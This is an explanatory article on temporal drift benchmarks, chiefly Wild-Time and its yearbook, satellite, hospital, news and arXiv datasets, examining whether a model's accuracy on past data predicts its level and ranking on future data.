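# Temporal drift benchmarks and whether accuracy on past data predicts accuracy on future data

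## What would it mean for past accuracy to predict future accuracy?

A machine-learning model learns from examples collected up to some date, and people then use it on cases that arise later. Before that, its builders usually estimate its accuracy by holding back a random part of the collected examples from training and measuring the share that the model labels correctly. This estimate is sound as long as later cases resemble the collected ones, but often they do not, because the world changes. Researchers call the resulting change in the data temporal drift, or temporal distribution shift. They study it with time-split datasets, in which every example has a date and all the training examples come before all the test examples.

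One example is a collection of 37,921 American high-school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, where the task is to label each sitter male or female. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of five time-split datasets, trained a classifier on the portraits from 1930 to 1970. It was right on 98.0% of held-back portraits from those years but only 79.5% of portraits from 1971 to 2013, where guessing would get about half. The later figure varied by several points between training runs. Hairstyles, clothes and the habit of smiling at the camera had all changed. Anyone who deployed the classifier in 1970 expecting 98% accuracy would have badly overestimated how many portraits it would get right. The two percentages don't show whether that person would also have picked the wrong classifier.

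### A distribution for each date

For each time t, the data have a probability distribution P_t, where P_t(x, y) is the probability of meeting input x together with label y at that time. Here x is a photograph, y is the sex of its sitter, and t is a year. Yao and colleagues treat the training data as a mixture of the distributions for years up to the training cutoff, the last date from which the model has data, and the test data as a mixture of the distributions for later years. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the training years, and future accuracy is accuracy on examples dated after the cutoff. The time gap is the time between the cutoff and the date of the test data, so a portrait from 1995 has a time gap of 25 years if the cutoff is 1970.

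This set-up assumes no relationship between P_1970 and P_1971. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) therefore urge caution about claims to generalize to the future without later data or a robust assumption about how the data are generated. If past accuracy does predict future accuracy somewhere, it is because of how the data there happened to change.

Data can change over time in several ways. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the correct label for a given input stays the same. For example, photographs may get sharper and haircuts longer, but a portrait of a girl keeps the same label. Under *label shift*, the shares of the classes, P(y), change, as when a news site that once ran mostly travel pieces comes to run mostly crime stories. Under *concept shift*, the probability of a label given the input, P(y | x), changes. Yao and colleagues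 give an example from the titles of scientific preprints, where the phrase "neural network attack" at first indicated computer security and gradually came to indicate machine learning. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), which compares neural-network designs on drifting data, describes the same three kinds of shift and notes that they rarely occur alone in practice.

Covariate shift lowers the accuracy of ordinary classifiers because they are accurate mainly on inputs like those in their training data, but it doesn't affect a classifier that labels every possible portrait correctly. Concept shift harms even a classifier that was perfect at the cutoff, because the correct labels have changed. Label shift can change a model's overall accuracy even when its accuracy on each class stays the same, because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, weighted by each class's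 share of the data.

### Level and order

"Past accuracy predicts future accuracy" can be a claim about level, that a model will be as accurate on future data as it was on past data. It can also be a claim about order, that the more accurate of two models on past data will also be the more accurate on future data, even if their accuracy changes. Three invented models illustrate the difference.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Future accuracy |
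|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 87% |
| B | 90% | 78% |
| C | 80% | 63% |

The level claim fails for all three, by 8, 12 and 17 points, so no single correction would fix it. The order claim holds for all three. A hospital needs the level claim to hold if it must plan for a certain number of wrong predictions, but the order claim is enough if it only has to choose among A, B and C.

Drift can also change which model is more accurate, and label shift is the simplest example. Suppose that 80% of cases belong to one class and 20% to another. Model D gets 95% of the common class right and 70% of the rare one, for 90% overall. Model E gets 85% of both right, for 85% overall. If the classes drift to equal shares, D falls to 82.5% and E stays at 85%. D is now less accurate than E, even though neither model has changed and every input has kept its correct label.

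Classical theory limits how much a model's accuracy can change, but it doesn't guarantee that the more accurate of two models will stay ahead. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the theory's guarantees as |acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′), meaning that a model f's accuracies on an old distribution D and a new one D′ differ by no more than some distance between the distributions. If that distance is 0.2, a model with 95% accuracy on the old distribution could score anywhere from 75% to 100% on the new one, and a model with 90% could score anywhere from 70% to 100%, so either could be more accurate on the new distribution.

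According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, rankings of image classifiers carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but their accuracies do not. To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembles the standard photo collection ImageNet only in size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it, the ranking was the same. Stability across datasets does not guarantee stability across years, however. The essay also warns that this stability does not extend to language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding weak models to the comparison can reorder the leaders.

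Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, scored 19 open language models on 12 dated datasets and tried to forecast each model's next score. For monthly scores, using the latest month instead of the average of all past months cut the forecast error by about a fifth, but it did not help them pick the best model. Much of the gain came from removing errors that the models had in common, and an error common to all models does not change their ranking.

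### One point per model

A scatter plot can show both claims. Each model is a point, with its in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and its future accuracy on the vertical. A model that lost no accuracy would sit on the diagonal y = x, so the level claim fails if the points fall below it. The order claim holds to the extent that the points slope upward with little scatter. Miller and colleagues found that, for many kinds of distribution shift, the points fall close to a straight line off the diagonal, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line.

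The pattern is much more precise after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and a percentage point matters more near that limit. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 60% to 61% removes only 2.5% of them. The *probit scale* replaces an accuracy a by Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve). The probit of a is the point on the horizontal axis of the bell curve that has a share a of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. Some researchers use the logit, log(a / (1 − a)), which has a similar effect.

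Miller and colleagues also give a toy case in which the probit is the natural scale. Two equally common classes have their centres at +μ and −μ in a space of d dimensions, and Gaussian noise of width σ spreads the examples around each centre. If a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin and lies at distance m from each class centre, its accuracy is Φ(m/σ), so its probit accuracy is m/σ. If drift multiplies the centres by α and the noise by γ, every classifier's probit accuracy is multiplied by α/γ, so the models fall on a line with that slope. If drift also pushes the centres in a random direction, the points scatter around the line by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, provided that the classifiers were built without knowledge of that direction. Photographs do not follow this Gaussian model, so the toy case does not prove that real drift produces lines, but it helps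 explain why it might.

The fitted line has the form

Φ⁻¹(future accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + intercept.

The slope is the rise in future accuracy per unit of in-distribution accuracy. Changing the intercept moves the whole line up or down. R² is the share of the variation in the models' future accuracies that the line accounts for, and it is 1 when every point lies on the line. Models A, B and C above lie, up to rounding, on a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5. For B, the line gives 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78, and Φ(0.78) is 78%.

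An example with two models shows what the slope means to a buyer. One model has 90% in-distribution accuracy, and a more expensive one has 95%. The 90% model reaches 78% on future data in every case, and only the slope varies.

| Probit slope | Future accuracy of the 90% model | Future accuracy of the 95% model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 83% |
| 0 | 78% | 78% |

At slope 1, the lead grows from 5 points to 9, because the same difference on the probit scale corresponds to more percentage points near the middle of the range than near the top. At slope 0.5, the lead is still about 5 points, although it has halved on the probit scale. A slope of 0.5 on raw percentages would have cut it to 2.5, so a slope means little without its scale. At slope 0, the in-distribution score doesn't help the buyer choose, so they should take the cheaper model.

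Even when R² is high, a model that scores slightly higher than another on past data may score lower on future data. For example, if a set of models has in-distribution accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, about two-thirds of them might score between 69% and 93%. If their future accuracies scatter randomly around a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of 0.07 on the same scale, R² is 0.98. But two of these models at 94% and 95% in-distribution differ by only 0.09 on the probit scale, so the scatter would reverse their order on future data nearly one time in five.

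### Decay and effective robustness

*Decay* is in-distribution accuracy minus future accuracy, in percentage points. For example, a hypothetical model F with 90% in-distribution accuracy and 82% future accuracy has a decay of 8 points.

*Effective robustness* compares the model with the line instead of the diagonal. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) defines it as ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)), where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the line's prediction of acc₂ for a model with acc₁ = x. The line through A, B and C predicts 78% for a model at 90%, so F has an effective robustness of +4 points. Model A decays by 8 points, as F does, but has an effective robustness of zero.

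A is still the better model to have, since it gets 87% on future data and F gets 82%. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that a more robust model can be less accurate on the shifted test set. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%, and they call the first more robust. This definition suits their purpose, which is to find out whether a training method does something beyond raising accuracy in general. To catch methods that raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, they add *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes in a given model. One such method is training image models to withstand deliberate pixel changes. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, models trained this way averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness, but the relative robustness of the training, measured on one standard network design,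 averaged −8.5 points.

The value of ρ also depends on the models used to draw the line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) gives one line for models trained on ImageNet and another for models trained on a different photo collection, so a claim that a model is "above the line" needs to specify which line.

Results on real portraits show that the model with the lowest decay can be much less accurate on future data than its competitors. Holzinger and Colletti trained 21 models on the yearbook data at many different cutoffs and averaged the results. Their smallest multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in assumptions about image structure, had the lowest decay, 7.1 points. Their largest convolutional network, which looks for small local patterns, lost 13.7 points. But the convolutional network averaged 79.0% on future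 portraits, the best of the 21, while the perceptron averaged 62.3%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that in-distribution accuracy does not predict temporal robustness, but by robustness they largely mean low decay, so their conclusion is not a reason to deploy the perceptron. They also report, however, that the leading designs lose their advantage at the longest time gaps.

### The accuracy matrix

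A single split yields one in-distribution figure and one future figure for each model design. To see how these depend on the date, researchers retrain the same design at several cutoffs and test every version on every period. They collect the results in an *accuracy matrix*, whose entry (i, j) is the accuracy on period j of a model trained on data through period i. An invented one for portraits:

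| Trained through | Tested on 1950s | Tested on 1960s | Tested on 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 94% | 85% | 74% |
| 1960s | 93% | 95% | 83% |
| 1970s | 92% | 94% | 96% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows in-distribution accuracy, where the test period is the same as the last training period. The cells to the right of the diagonal show future accuracy. In the top row, a model whose training data ends in the 1950s scores 85% one decade later and 74% two decades later. The cells to the left of the diagonal use held-out examples from older training periods and show whether a model has kept what it learned earlier. Holzinger and Colletti summarize such a matrix with three numbers: the mean of the diagonal (95% here), the mean of the cells to its right (81%), and the difference between them, a decay of 14 points.

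Conventions for computing in-distribution accuracy vary, which changes the published figures. Yao and colleagues average over all the training periods, which gives 94% for the middle row (the mean of 93% and 95%). The decay for that row is then 11 points, compared with 12 if only the diagonal is used.

A more serious problem is that decay reflects both drift and the difficulty of the test period. Holzinger and Colletti's largest convolutional network, with a cutoff in 1978, scored 85.9% on held-out portraits from that year and averaged 91.4% over the later years. Its decay was negative, presumably because the later portraits were easier to tell apart. Comparing cells down a column avoids this problem because the test period stays fixed. In the invented matrix, the model trained only through the 1960s scores 83% on the 1970s, while the model also trained on the 1970s scores 96%, so stale training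 data lowers accuracy by 13 points. Thomas and colleagues make the equivalent comparison for language models. They take the test loss (a measure of prediction error) on year t of a model trained on year s, and subtract the loss on year t of a model trained on year t.

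## Which datasets test models on later years, and how much accuracy is lost?

The yearbook portraits are one of five time-split datasets in Wild-Time. Yao and colleagues assembled the benchmark to test models on changes that had happened naturally over the years, because earlier benchmarks mostly tested other kinds of change. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets, concentrates on differences between sources of data and between subgroups of a population. Benchmarks for continual learning, in which a model learns from a stream of data, often use artificial changes, such as dividing the classes of one photo collection into a series of tasks. One case of natural change that Yao and colleagues cite is a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the true incidence in 2013.

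### The five datasets

Each dataset has one main split between past and future. Yao and colleagues give the following sizes in their appendix.

| Dataset | Training years | Test years | Training examples | Held-out examples from the training years | Examples from the test years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 14,901 | 1,677 | 21,439 |
| FMoW-Time | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 76,863 | 22,810 | 42,023 |
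| MIMIC-IV | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 | 29,145 | 124,907 |
| HuffPost | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 35,558 | 3,948 | 24,397 |
| arXiv | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 1,017,448 | 113,045 | 927,449 |

The Yearbook portraits come from 128 high schools in 27 American states. Yao and colleagues left out the years before 1930, which have few portraits, and shrank the greyscale images from 96 × 96 pixels to 32 × 32 to make them download faster. The cutoff is 1970 and the portraits run to 2013, so the time gap reaches 43 years, compared with at most six in the other four datasets.

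FMoW-Time consists of colour satellite images from more than 200 countries. The model has to decide which of 62 uses the land or buildings have, such as park or residential area. Yao and colleagues took the images from the WILDS version of the Functional Map of the World dataset and used DenseNet101, a large convolutional network, as their model. About three-quarters of the training images date from 2010 to 2012, and each year from 2002 to 2008 contributes fewer than 3,000.

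FMoW-Time also separates its examples by place. WILDS assigns each location to only one split, so neither the held-out past images nor the future images show places from the training images. A model therefore can't do better on the past images just because it has seen the same buildings before. For 2013 onwards, Yao and colleagues also hold out a random tenth of each year's images for tests in which those years become training years, but these images may show places that are also in the training images.

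MIMIC-IV contains anonymized records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each example is one admission, and the input is a list of the patient's diagnoses and treatments in ICD-9, a standard set of medical codes. The dataset has two tasks, which bring the benchmark's total to six. The *readmission* task is to predict whether the patient will be back in hospital within 15 days, and the *mortality* task is to predict whether the patient will die during the stay.

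To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV gives admission dates only as three-year ranges. That leaves two periods for training and two for testing, so the dataset cannot show how accuracy changes from year to year. An admission in the 2014–2016 block could fall a few days or almost three years after the cutoff. Yao and colleagues also held out a random fifth of admissions rather than patients, so a patient with several admissions could appear in both the training and held-out data. This might make the in-distribution score higher than it would be on new patients.

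HuffPost consists of headlines from the American news site, and the task is to predict an article's category from its headline. The source data have 41 categories, but Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 that occur in every year, including Business, Crime, Sports and Travel. This excludes an ordinary kind of change, because news sites add categories and a classifier can't predict one that didn't exist at its cutoff. Accuracy would presumably fall further on the full set of categories.

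The arXiv dataset contains the titles of about two million papers from the preprint server arXiv, and the task is to choose each paper's main subject category from 172. The model for both text datasets is DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model.

Yao and colleagues sorted the papers in the arXiv dataset by the date of their last update, so a paper posted in 2012 and revised in 2018 may count as a 2018 paper. This seems to affect many papers, because the yearly totals go from 69,400 in 2008 to 229,161 in 2009 and back to 56,295 in 2010, and new submissions alone are unlikely to explain such jumps. If some of the "future" titles are older than the cutoff, the dataset probably understates how much accuracy falls on papers first posted after it.

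### Disagreements about sizes and years

The appendix tables are the best source for the sizes of the Wild-Time datasets, because Yao and colleagues give inconsistent sizes elsewhere in the paper. The main text lists 33,431 examples for Yearbook and 216,487 for MIMIC-IV, while the overview figure lists 37,189 and 270,617. The larger numbers are the full datasets. The smaller ones match the sum of the training portions over all years, which leaves out the held-out tenth or fifth. For FMoW-Time, the overview figure lists 118,886 images, which omits the 22,810 held-out images from the training years. The full dataset has 141,696.

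The appendix has two small errors about Yearbook. The 21,439 future portraits in the table above include those from 1970, which is also a training year. Without them, about 20,600 remain. The appendix also describes a random 10% of each year's portraits as training data and 90% as validation data, but its own table gives the reverse.

The main text and appendix of Yao and colleagues' paper also give different years. The main text puts the FMoW-Time training data up to 2015 and the test data in 2016 and 2017. The appendix is worded inconsistently, but its table of sizes places the split between 2012 and 2013. This discrepancy matters more than the others because it changes the longest time gap from two years to five. The main text also lists MIMIC-IV as ending in 2020 instead of 2019, HuffPost as ending in 2022 instead of 2018, and the Yearbook test period as lasting 30 years instead of 43.

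In January 2023, Yao and colleagues revised their preprint to fix problems with the FMoW dataset, which they renamed FMoW-Time. The published conference paper has the same corrected results. But the Wild-Time project's web page, *A benchmark for in-the-wild distribution shift over time*, still has an older leaderboard, where ordinary training scores 51.99% on future satellite images instead of the corrected 54.07%. A researcher who compared a new method with the leaderboard could therefore report a two-point gain that came only from the change in the data.

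### Two ways to score a model

The simpler of Wild-Time's two protocols is Eval-Fix, which uses the single split in the table. Yao and colleagues train a model once, on the training years, and then measure its performance R_t on each test period t. They report the mean and the minimum of these values:

Avg = (1/|T_test|) × Σ R_t, summed over all t in T_test

Worst = min R_t, over all t in T_test

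Here T_test is the set of test periods and |T_test| is their number. The mean weights every period equally, whatever its size, so for HuffPost the 3,890 headlines from 2018 count as much as the 11,721 from 2016. Yao and colleagues average in-distribution accuracy over periods in the same way, so in FMoW-Time the 349 held-out images from 2007 count as much as the 6,438 from 2012.

Eval-Stream imitates a company that updates its model regularly. After each period t, Yao and colleagues update the model and test it on the next K periods only. R_{t,j} is then the performance on period j of the model as it stood after period t, which makes it an entry of an accuracy matrix:

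Avg_stream = (1/(|T| × K)) × Σ_t Σ_j R_{t,j}, with j running from t+1 to t+K

Worst_stream = (1/|T|) × Σ_t min_j R_{t,j}, with the same range for j

T is the set of all periods. As written, the formulas run past the end of the data because the last period has no later periods to test on, so the sum has to stop early enough to leave K periods for testing.

The invented portrait matrix in the previous section shows how Eval-Fix and Eval-Stream scores can differ. Under Eval-Fix with a cutoff at the end of the 1950s, the model scores 85% on the 1960s and 74% on the 1970s, so the average is 79.5% and the worst is 74%. Under Eval-Stream with K = 1, the model scores 85% on the 1960s after training through the 1950s and 83% on the 1970s after training through the 1960s, so the average is 84%. The stream score is higher here because it leaves out the longest gap between training and testing.

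Yao and colleagues set K to ten years for Yearbook, six for FMoW-Time and arXiv, and three for HuffPost and MIMIC-IV (a single block in MIMIC-IV). On Yearbook, Eval-Fix averages over portraits from 1 to 43 years after one cutoff, while Eval-Stream averages over many cutoffs but tests at most ten years ahead of each. The 2026 studies by Holzinger and Colletti and by Thomas and colleagues also score models at many dates.

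### How much accuracy ordinary training loses

The baseline in Wild-Time is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which is ordinary training to make the average error on the training examples as small as possible. It pools all the past data and does not use the dates. Yao and colleagues obtained the results below with ERM under Eval-Fix. Each is a mean over three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

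| Task | Held-out past data | Future data, average | Future data, worst period | Drop in points | Drop relative to the past score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 97.99 (1.40) | 79.50 (6.23) | 63.09 | 18.5 | 18.9% |
| FMoW-Time | 58.07 (0.15) | 54.07 (0.25) | 46.00 | 4.0 | 6.9% |
| MIMIC-IV readmission | 73.00 (2.94) | 61.33 (3.45) | 59.46 | 11.7 | 16.0% |
| MIMIC-IV mortality (AUC) | 90.89 (0.59) | 72.89 (8.96) | 65.80 | 18.0 | 19.8% |
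| HuffPost | 79.40 (0.05) | 70.42 (1.15) | 68.71 | 9.0 | 11.3% |
| arXiv | 53.78 (0.16) | 45.94 (0.97) | 44.09 | 7.8 | 14.6% |

Yao and colleagues score the mortality predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy, because far more patients survive than die, and a model that predicted survival for everyone would have a high accuracy and be useless. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. An 18-point drop in AUC is serious, but it does not mean that the model mislabels 18 more patients in every hundred.

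The mean drop over the six tasks is 11.5 points, or 14.6% of the past score. Over the five tasks that use accuracy, it is 10.2 points. Yao and colleagues report "an average performance drop of 20%" under both protocols in their abstract, but their ERM results under Eval-Fix do not support that number, because no task loses as much as 20 points or 20% of its past score.

The 20% may be left over from an earlier version of the benchmark. At a 2022 workshop, Yao and colleagues described seven datasets and nine training methods, with an average drop of 21%. Their later conference abstract still has seven datasets, including drug discovery, but 13 methods and a drop of 20%. The preprint and the published paper report the same 20% with five datasets. Alternatively, the figure may be an average over all 13 methods, some of which did much worse than ERM on some tasks. The drop to the worst period,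 rather than the average one, is 17.7 points, or 22.3% in relative terms, which doesn't match the 20% either.

Accuracy loss also varies widely between tasks, so an average drop is of little use for judging any one of them. The Yearbook classifier's error rate rises tenfold, from 2.0% to 20.5%, while the error rate on FMoW-Time rises by only about a tenth, from 41.9% to 45.9%. Yearbook's accuracy drop is under five times as large as FMoW-Time's in percentage points, but about twelve times as large on the probit scale (1.23 versus 0.10 units).

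Some of the drops are also uncertain. The mortality score on future data has a standard deviation of 9 points over only three runs, so another three runs could easily produce a mean several points higher or lower. Yearbook has the same problem to a lesser degree. Three runs are too few to show that one training method beats another by two or three points on these tasks. The 4-point drop on FMoW-Time is small, but the runs hardly differ from each other, so the drop is real for this model and this split.

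### How the choice of datasets and dates affects the drop

Yao and colleagues included a dataset in Wild-Time only if it met three conditions. The data had to have dates and change naturally over time, accuracy had to fall substantially from the training years to the test years, and it had to fall gradually from one period to the next. They wanted gradual change because other benchmarks already covered sudden change and a model has a better chance of extrapolating a gradual change than of predicting a sudden one.

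These conditions suit the purpose of the benchmark, because a dataset on which ordinary training keeps its accuracy would show no difference between methods for resisting drift. But they also mean that Wild-Time can't show how common decay is. If accuracy fell substantially on 20 of 100 dated datasets, a benchmark with Wild-Time's entry rule could draw only on those 20, and it would show decay on every task. The drop in accuracy on all six tasks is therefore almost no evidence about whether accuracy will fall on a new dataset.

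Yao and colleagues chose the split dates in a similar way. For each dataset, they ran ERM on every split from 40% past and 60% future to 80% past and 20% future, and kept the one with the largest gap between past and future accuracy. If the percentages refer to years, Yearbook had 34 possible splits and MIMIC-IV had two. A cutoff picked at random would usually give a smaller drop than the published one. When results vary by several points between training runs, the split with the largest measured drop is also likely to be one where chance made the drop look bigger.

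Holzinger and Colletti's results on the same portraits are consistent with this. Averaged over many cutoffs, the network that did best on future portraits lost 13.7 points of accuracy, compared with 18.5 in Wild-Time. The comparison is loose because the two papers use different networks and compute in-distribution accuracy differently.

The search for the widest gap makes the results a poor guide to the loss that a hospital or a news site should expect, but they can still be used to compare models because every model is tested on the same split. Yao and colleagues tuned each method's settings, such as the learning rate, by cross-validation on the training years alone, so no method benefited from tuning on the test years.

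Two datasets, Drug-BA (drug discovery) and Precipitation (weather), failed the conditions, and Yao and colleagues discuss them in an appendix. They presumably brought the earlier total to seven. The related-work section still refers to seven datasets, and the settings of the software package on the Wild-Time page still include "drug". The main text gives sudden change as an example of what disqualified a dataset. This is a reasonable ground for exclusion from a benchmark of gradual drift, but models in use also face sudden changes, and Wild-Time does not estimate how much accuracy they lose as a result.

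Accuracy may fall because the later examples are harder, not because the model is out of date. To control for this, Yao and colleagues trained models with ERM on examples from both the past and future years and tested them on both. If the later examples were harder, these models would still do worse on them. Yao and colleagues conclude that the drops in accuracy come from distribution shift rather than a difference in difficulty.

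## What changes over time in these datasets?

Covariate, label and concept shift call for different remedies, and some of these shifts are more likely than others to make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Yao and colleagues describe what changed in each Wild-Time dataset, but most of their description is interpretation. They measured accuracy by period and the share of each class over time, and found that class shares changed in every dataset.

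### Portraits

Yao and colleagues attribute the drift in Yearbook to changes in fashion, social norms and the population. They did not count smiles or haircuts, or test how much each change lowers accuracy. Holzinger and Colletti report that the two classes stay roughly balanced over the years, so label shift can explain little of the drop in accuracy. If a model were right on 90% of girls and 70% of boys, a rise in the girls' share from 50% to 55% would raise its overall accuracy by one percentage point.

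Some years are also harder than others, even for an up-to-date model. Holzinger and Colletti's largest convolutional network scored 97.1% on 1944 portraits with a cutoff in 1944, but only 85.9% on 1978 portraits with a cutoff in 1978. Each year has only about 150 held-out portraits, so chance could move either score by a few points, but it is very unlikely to explain an 11-point gap. Perhaps boys and girls looked more alike in the late 1970s. In Wild-Time, too, the models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, although the later ones are further from the cutoff.

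Holzinger and Colletti drew *gradient saliency maps* to find out which parts of a portrait their networks relied on. These maps show how strongly a model's output responds to a slight change in each pixel. They drew maps for three of their 21 models, once with training data through 1950 and once through 1970, and averaged each map over selected portraits from a later year. With the 1950 cutoff, the large convolutional network was sensitive to scattered points on the cheeks and mouth. With the 1970 cutoff, its sensitivity was concentrated in two spots at the eyes. A small residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) changed in a similar way, but its sensitivity stayed more spread out. The large multilayer perceptron was sensitive to the whole frame, including the background.

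Holzinger and Colletti suggest that fine local details make convolutional networks accurate within a period but also vulnerable to drift, while the perceptron uses coarser features that are less tied to any era. Their accuracy figures give this little support. The perceptron in the maps lost 12.2 points on future portraits and the residual network lost 12.3, although one map is diffuse and the other concentrated. The maps also highlight the eyes, while the changes that Holzinger and Colletti name are in hairstyles, clothing and image quality. In addition, the models with the 1970 cutoff had more training data, which might sharpen a map without any drift. Covering the eyes or the hair in later portraits and measuring accuracy again would test the explanation more directly. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that their analysis is descriptive and does not isolate the cues responsible.

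### Titles, headlines and satellite images

Yao and colleagues use two arXiv paper titles to illustrate how "neural network attack" moved from security to machine learning. "The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Setting", from the training years, is categorized under cryptography and security, while "Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation", from the test years, is categorized under machine learning. Both papers are about fooling a neural network, so this looks like concept shift, but two titles can't establish it, and Yao and colleagues give no yearly counts of the phrase in each category. Holzinger and Colletti built their own arXiv dataset from titles and abstracts, with only seven categories, and describe its drift as label and covariate shift instead. Most of their models lost only about 3 points of AUC on future papers. AUC depends little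 on class shares, so label shift would barely lower it. But their task was also much easier than choosing among 172 categories, so the small loss doesn't establish which kind of shift occurred.

For HuffPost, Yao and colleagues point to changes in the style and content of the news. Their training example is a headline about a faulty app in Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, filed under Tech, and their test example is about a Tesla crash that may have involved Autopilot. New names and events change the inputs, which is covariate shift. If editors also began to file the same kind of story in a different section, that would be concept shift, but Yao and colleagues did not check for it.

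Drift in FMoW-Time has been attributed to human activity and environmental change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses the WILDS version of these satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. The regions of the world make up different shares of the two sets, so part of the apparent change over time is a change in geography.

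### Two changes with the same fall in accuracy

A simplified version of the arXiv task shows why dates and accuracies are not enough to identify the kind of shift. Suppose every paper belongs to either security or machine learning, and a classifier's only input is whether the title contains the word "attack". In the past data, 20% of titles contain the word, and 65% of those papers are in security. Of the other 80%, 95% are in machine learning. The best rule is to answer "security" when the word is there and "machine learning" when it isn't, which is right for 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89% of papers.

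In one possible future, *growth*, the share of titles with "attack" rises to 60% and nothing else changes. This is covariate shift, and the rule's accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 65% = 77%. In another, *relabelling*, the share stays at 20%, but only 5% of the papers with "attack" in the title are in security. This is concept shift, and the rule's accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%.

Accuracy falls by 12 points under both growth and relabelling, but retraining on new papers helps only under relabelling, where the retrained classifier would always answer "machine learning" and be right 95% of the time. Under growth, the old rule is still the best one.

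The distribution at time t factors into P_t(x) × P_t(y | x), and both factors can change with t. A timestamp does not show which factors changed because it applies to the whole example. Checking whether P(y | x) has changed requires labels for the same x at both times. If x is a single yes-or-no feature, this only requires counting the labels for each value, but no photograph from 1950 appears again in 1985.

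The type of shift also depends on which inputs the model receives. Suppose that some "attack" titles are about computer networks and always belong to security, while the rest are about neural networks and always belong to machine learning. If the neural-network share of these titles rises from 35% to 95%, this is the relabelling case for a classifier that sees only the word "attack", but covariate shift for one that reads the full title, because every title keeps its category. Cai and colleagues produced the same effect with census records. Their model, trained to predict employment in West Virginia without data on education, scored 70% there but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The gap came mostly from a change in P(y | x). A new model trained in West Virginia with education added to the inputs reached 70% in Maryland. Shrinking the Yearbook portraits to 32 × 32 pixels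 could have a similar effect if it removes details that distinguish similar faces.

Label shift can also look like concept shift. In the example, 83% of past papers are in machine learning. If that share rises to 95% while word use in each field's titles stays the same, the proportion of papers with "attack" in the title that are in security falls from 65% to 32%. The word would then indicate machine learning instead of security, as Yao and colleagues describe, even though neither field has changed how it uses the word.

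### Training on the later period

One way to narrow down the cause is to train a model on later data and see whether the drop in accuracy disappears. Yao and colleagues did this in the appendix experiment described earlier by pooling the training data from all periods. The table compares the pooled model's scores on future data with those of a model trained in the ordinary way on past data alone.

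| Task | Held-out past data | Future data, trained on the past | Future data, trained on all periods | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 | 82% |
| FMoW-Time | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 93% |
| MIMIC-IV readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 | none |
| MIMIC-IV mortality (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 | 101% |
| HuffPost | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 | 86% |
| arXiv | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 | 79% |

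The table above uses the Yearbook score for ordinary training. The 82.0% in the appendix for the model trained on past data comes from a different training method, fine-tuning.

On five of the six tasks, most of the loss disappears with the pooled model, so the later examples are mostly not harder in themselves. Yearbook is a partial exception, because the pooled model still scored only 78.6% in its worst year. On readmission, the pooled model did worse than the model trained on the past. This could happen if the same medical codes came to imply a different risk of readmission, which would give the pooled model conflicting labels. But the original score varied by 3.5 points between runs, so the 4-point difference may be due to chance.

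The recovered shares may also be too high. The future test set contains every example from the later periods, and Yao and colleagues do not say that they kept these examples out of the pooled training data. If they didn't, the training data included most of the test set. This overlap can't explain much of the recovery on arXiv, because with the number of training steps in the main experiments, the model would have trained on only about a fifth of the titles, once each. On Yearbook and HuffPost, it would have trained on each example about three times, so memorization could have helped.

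Even a clear recovery in future accuracy after training on both periods would not distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. In the relabelling case, a classifier trained on equal numbers of past and future papers would learn to predict "machine learning" for every title. It would score 95% on future papers, but its accuracy on past papers would fall from 89% to 83%. The drop on past papers indicates concept shift, because no rule that ignores the date can be best in both periods. Under covariate shift, a flexible enough model with enough data can be as accurate on the past as before. Yao and colleagues report only the pooled model's future scores, so their results cannot distinguish the two.

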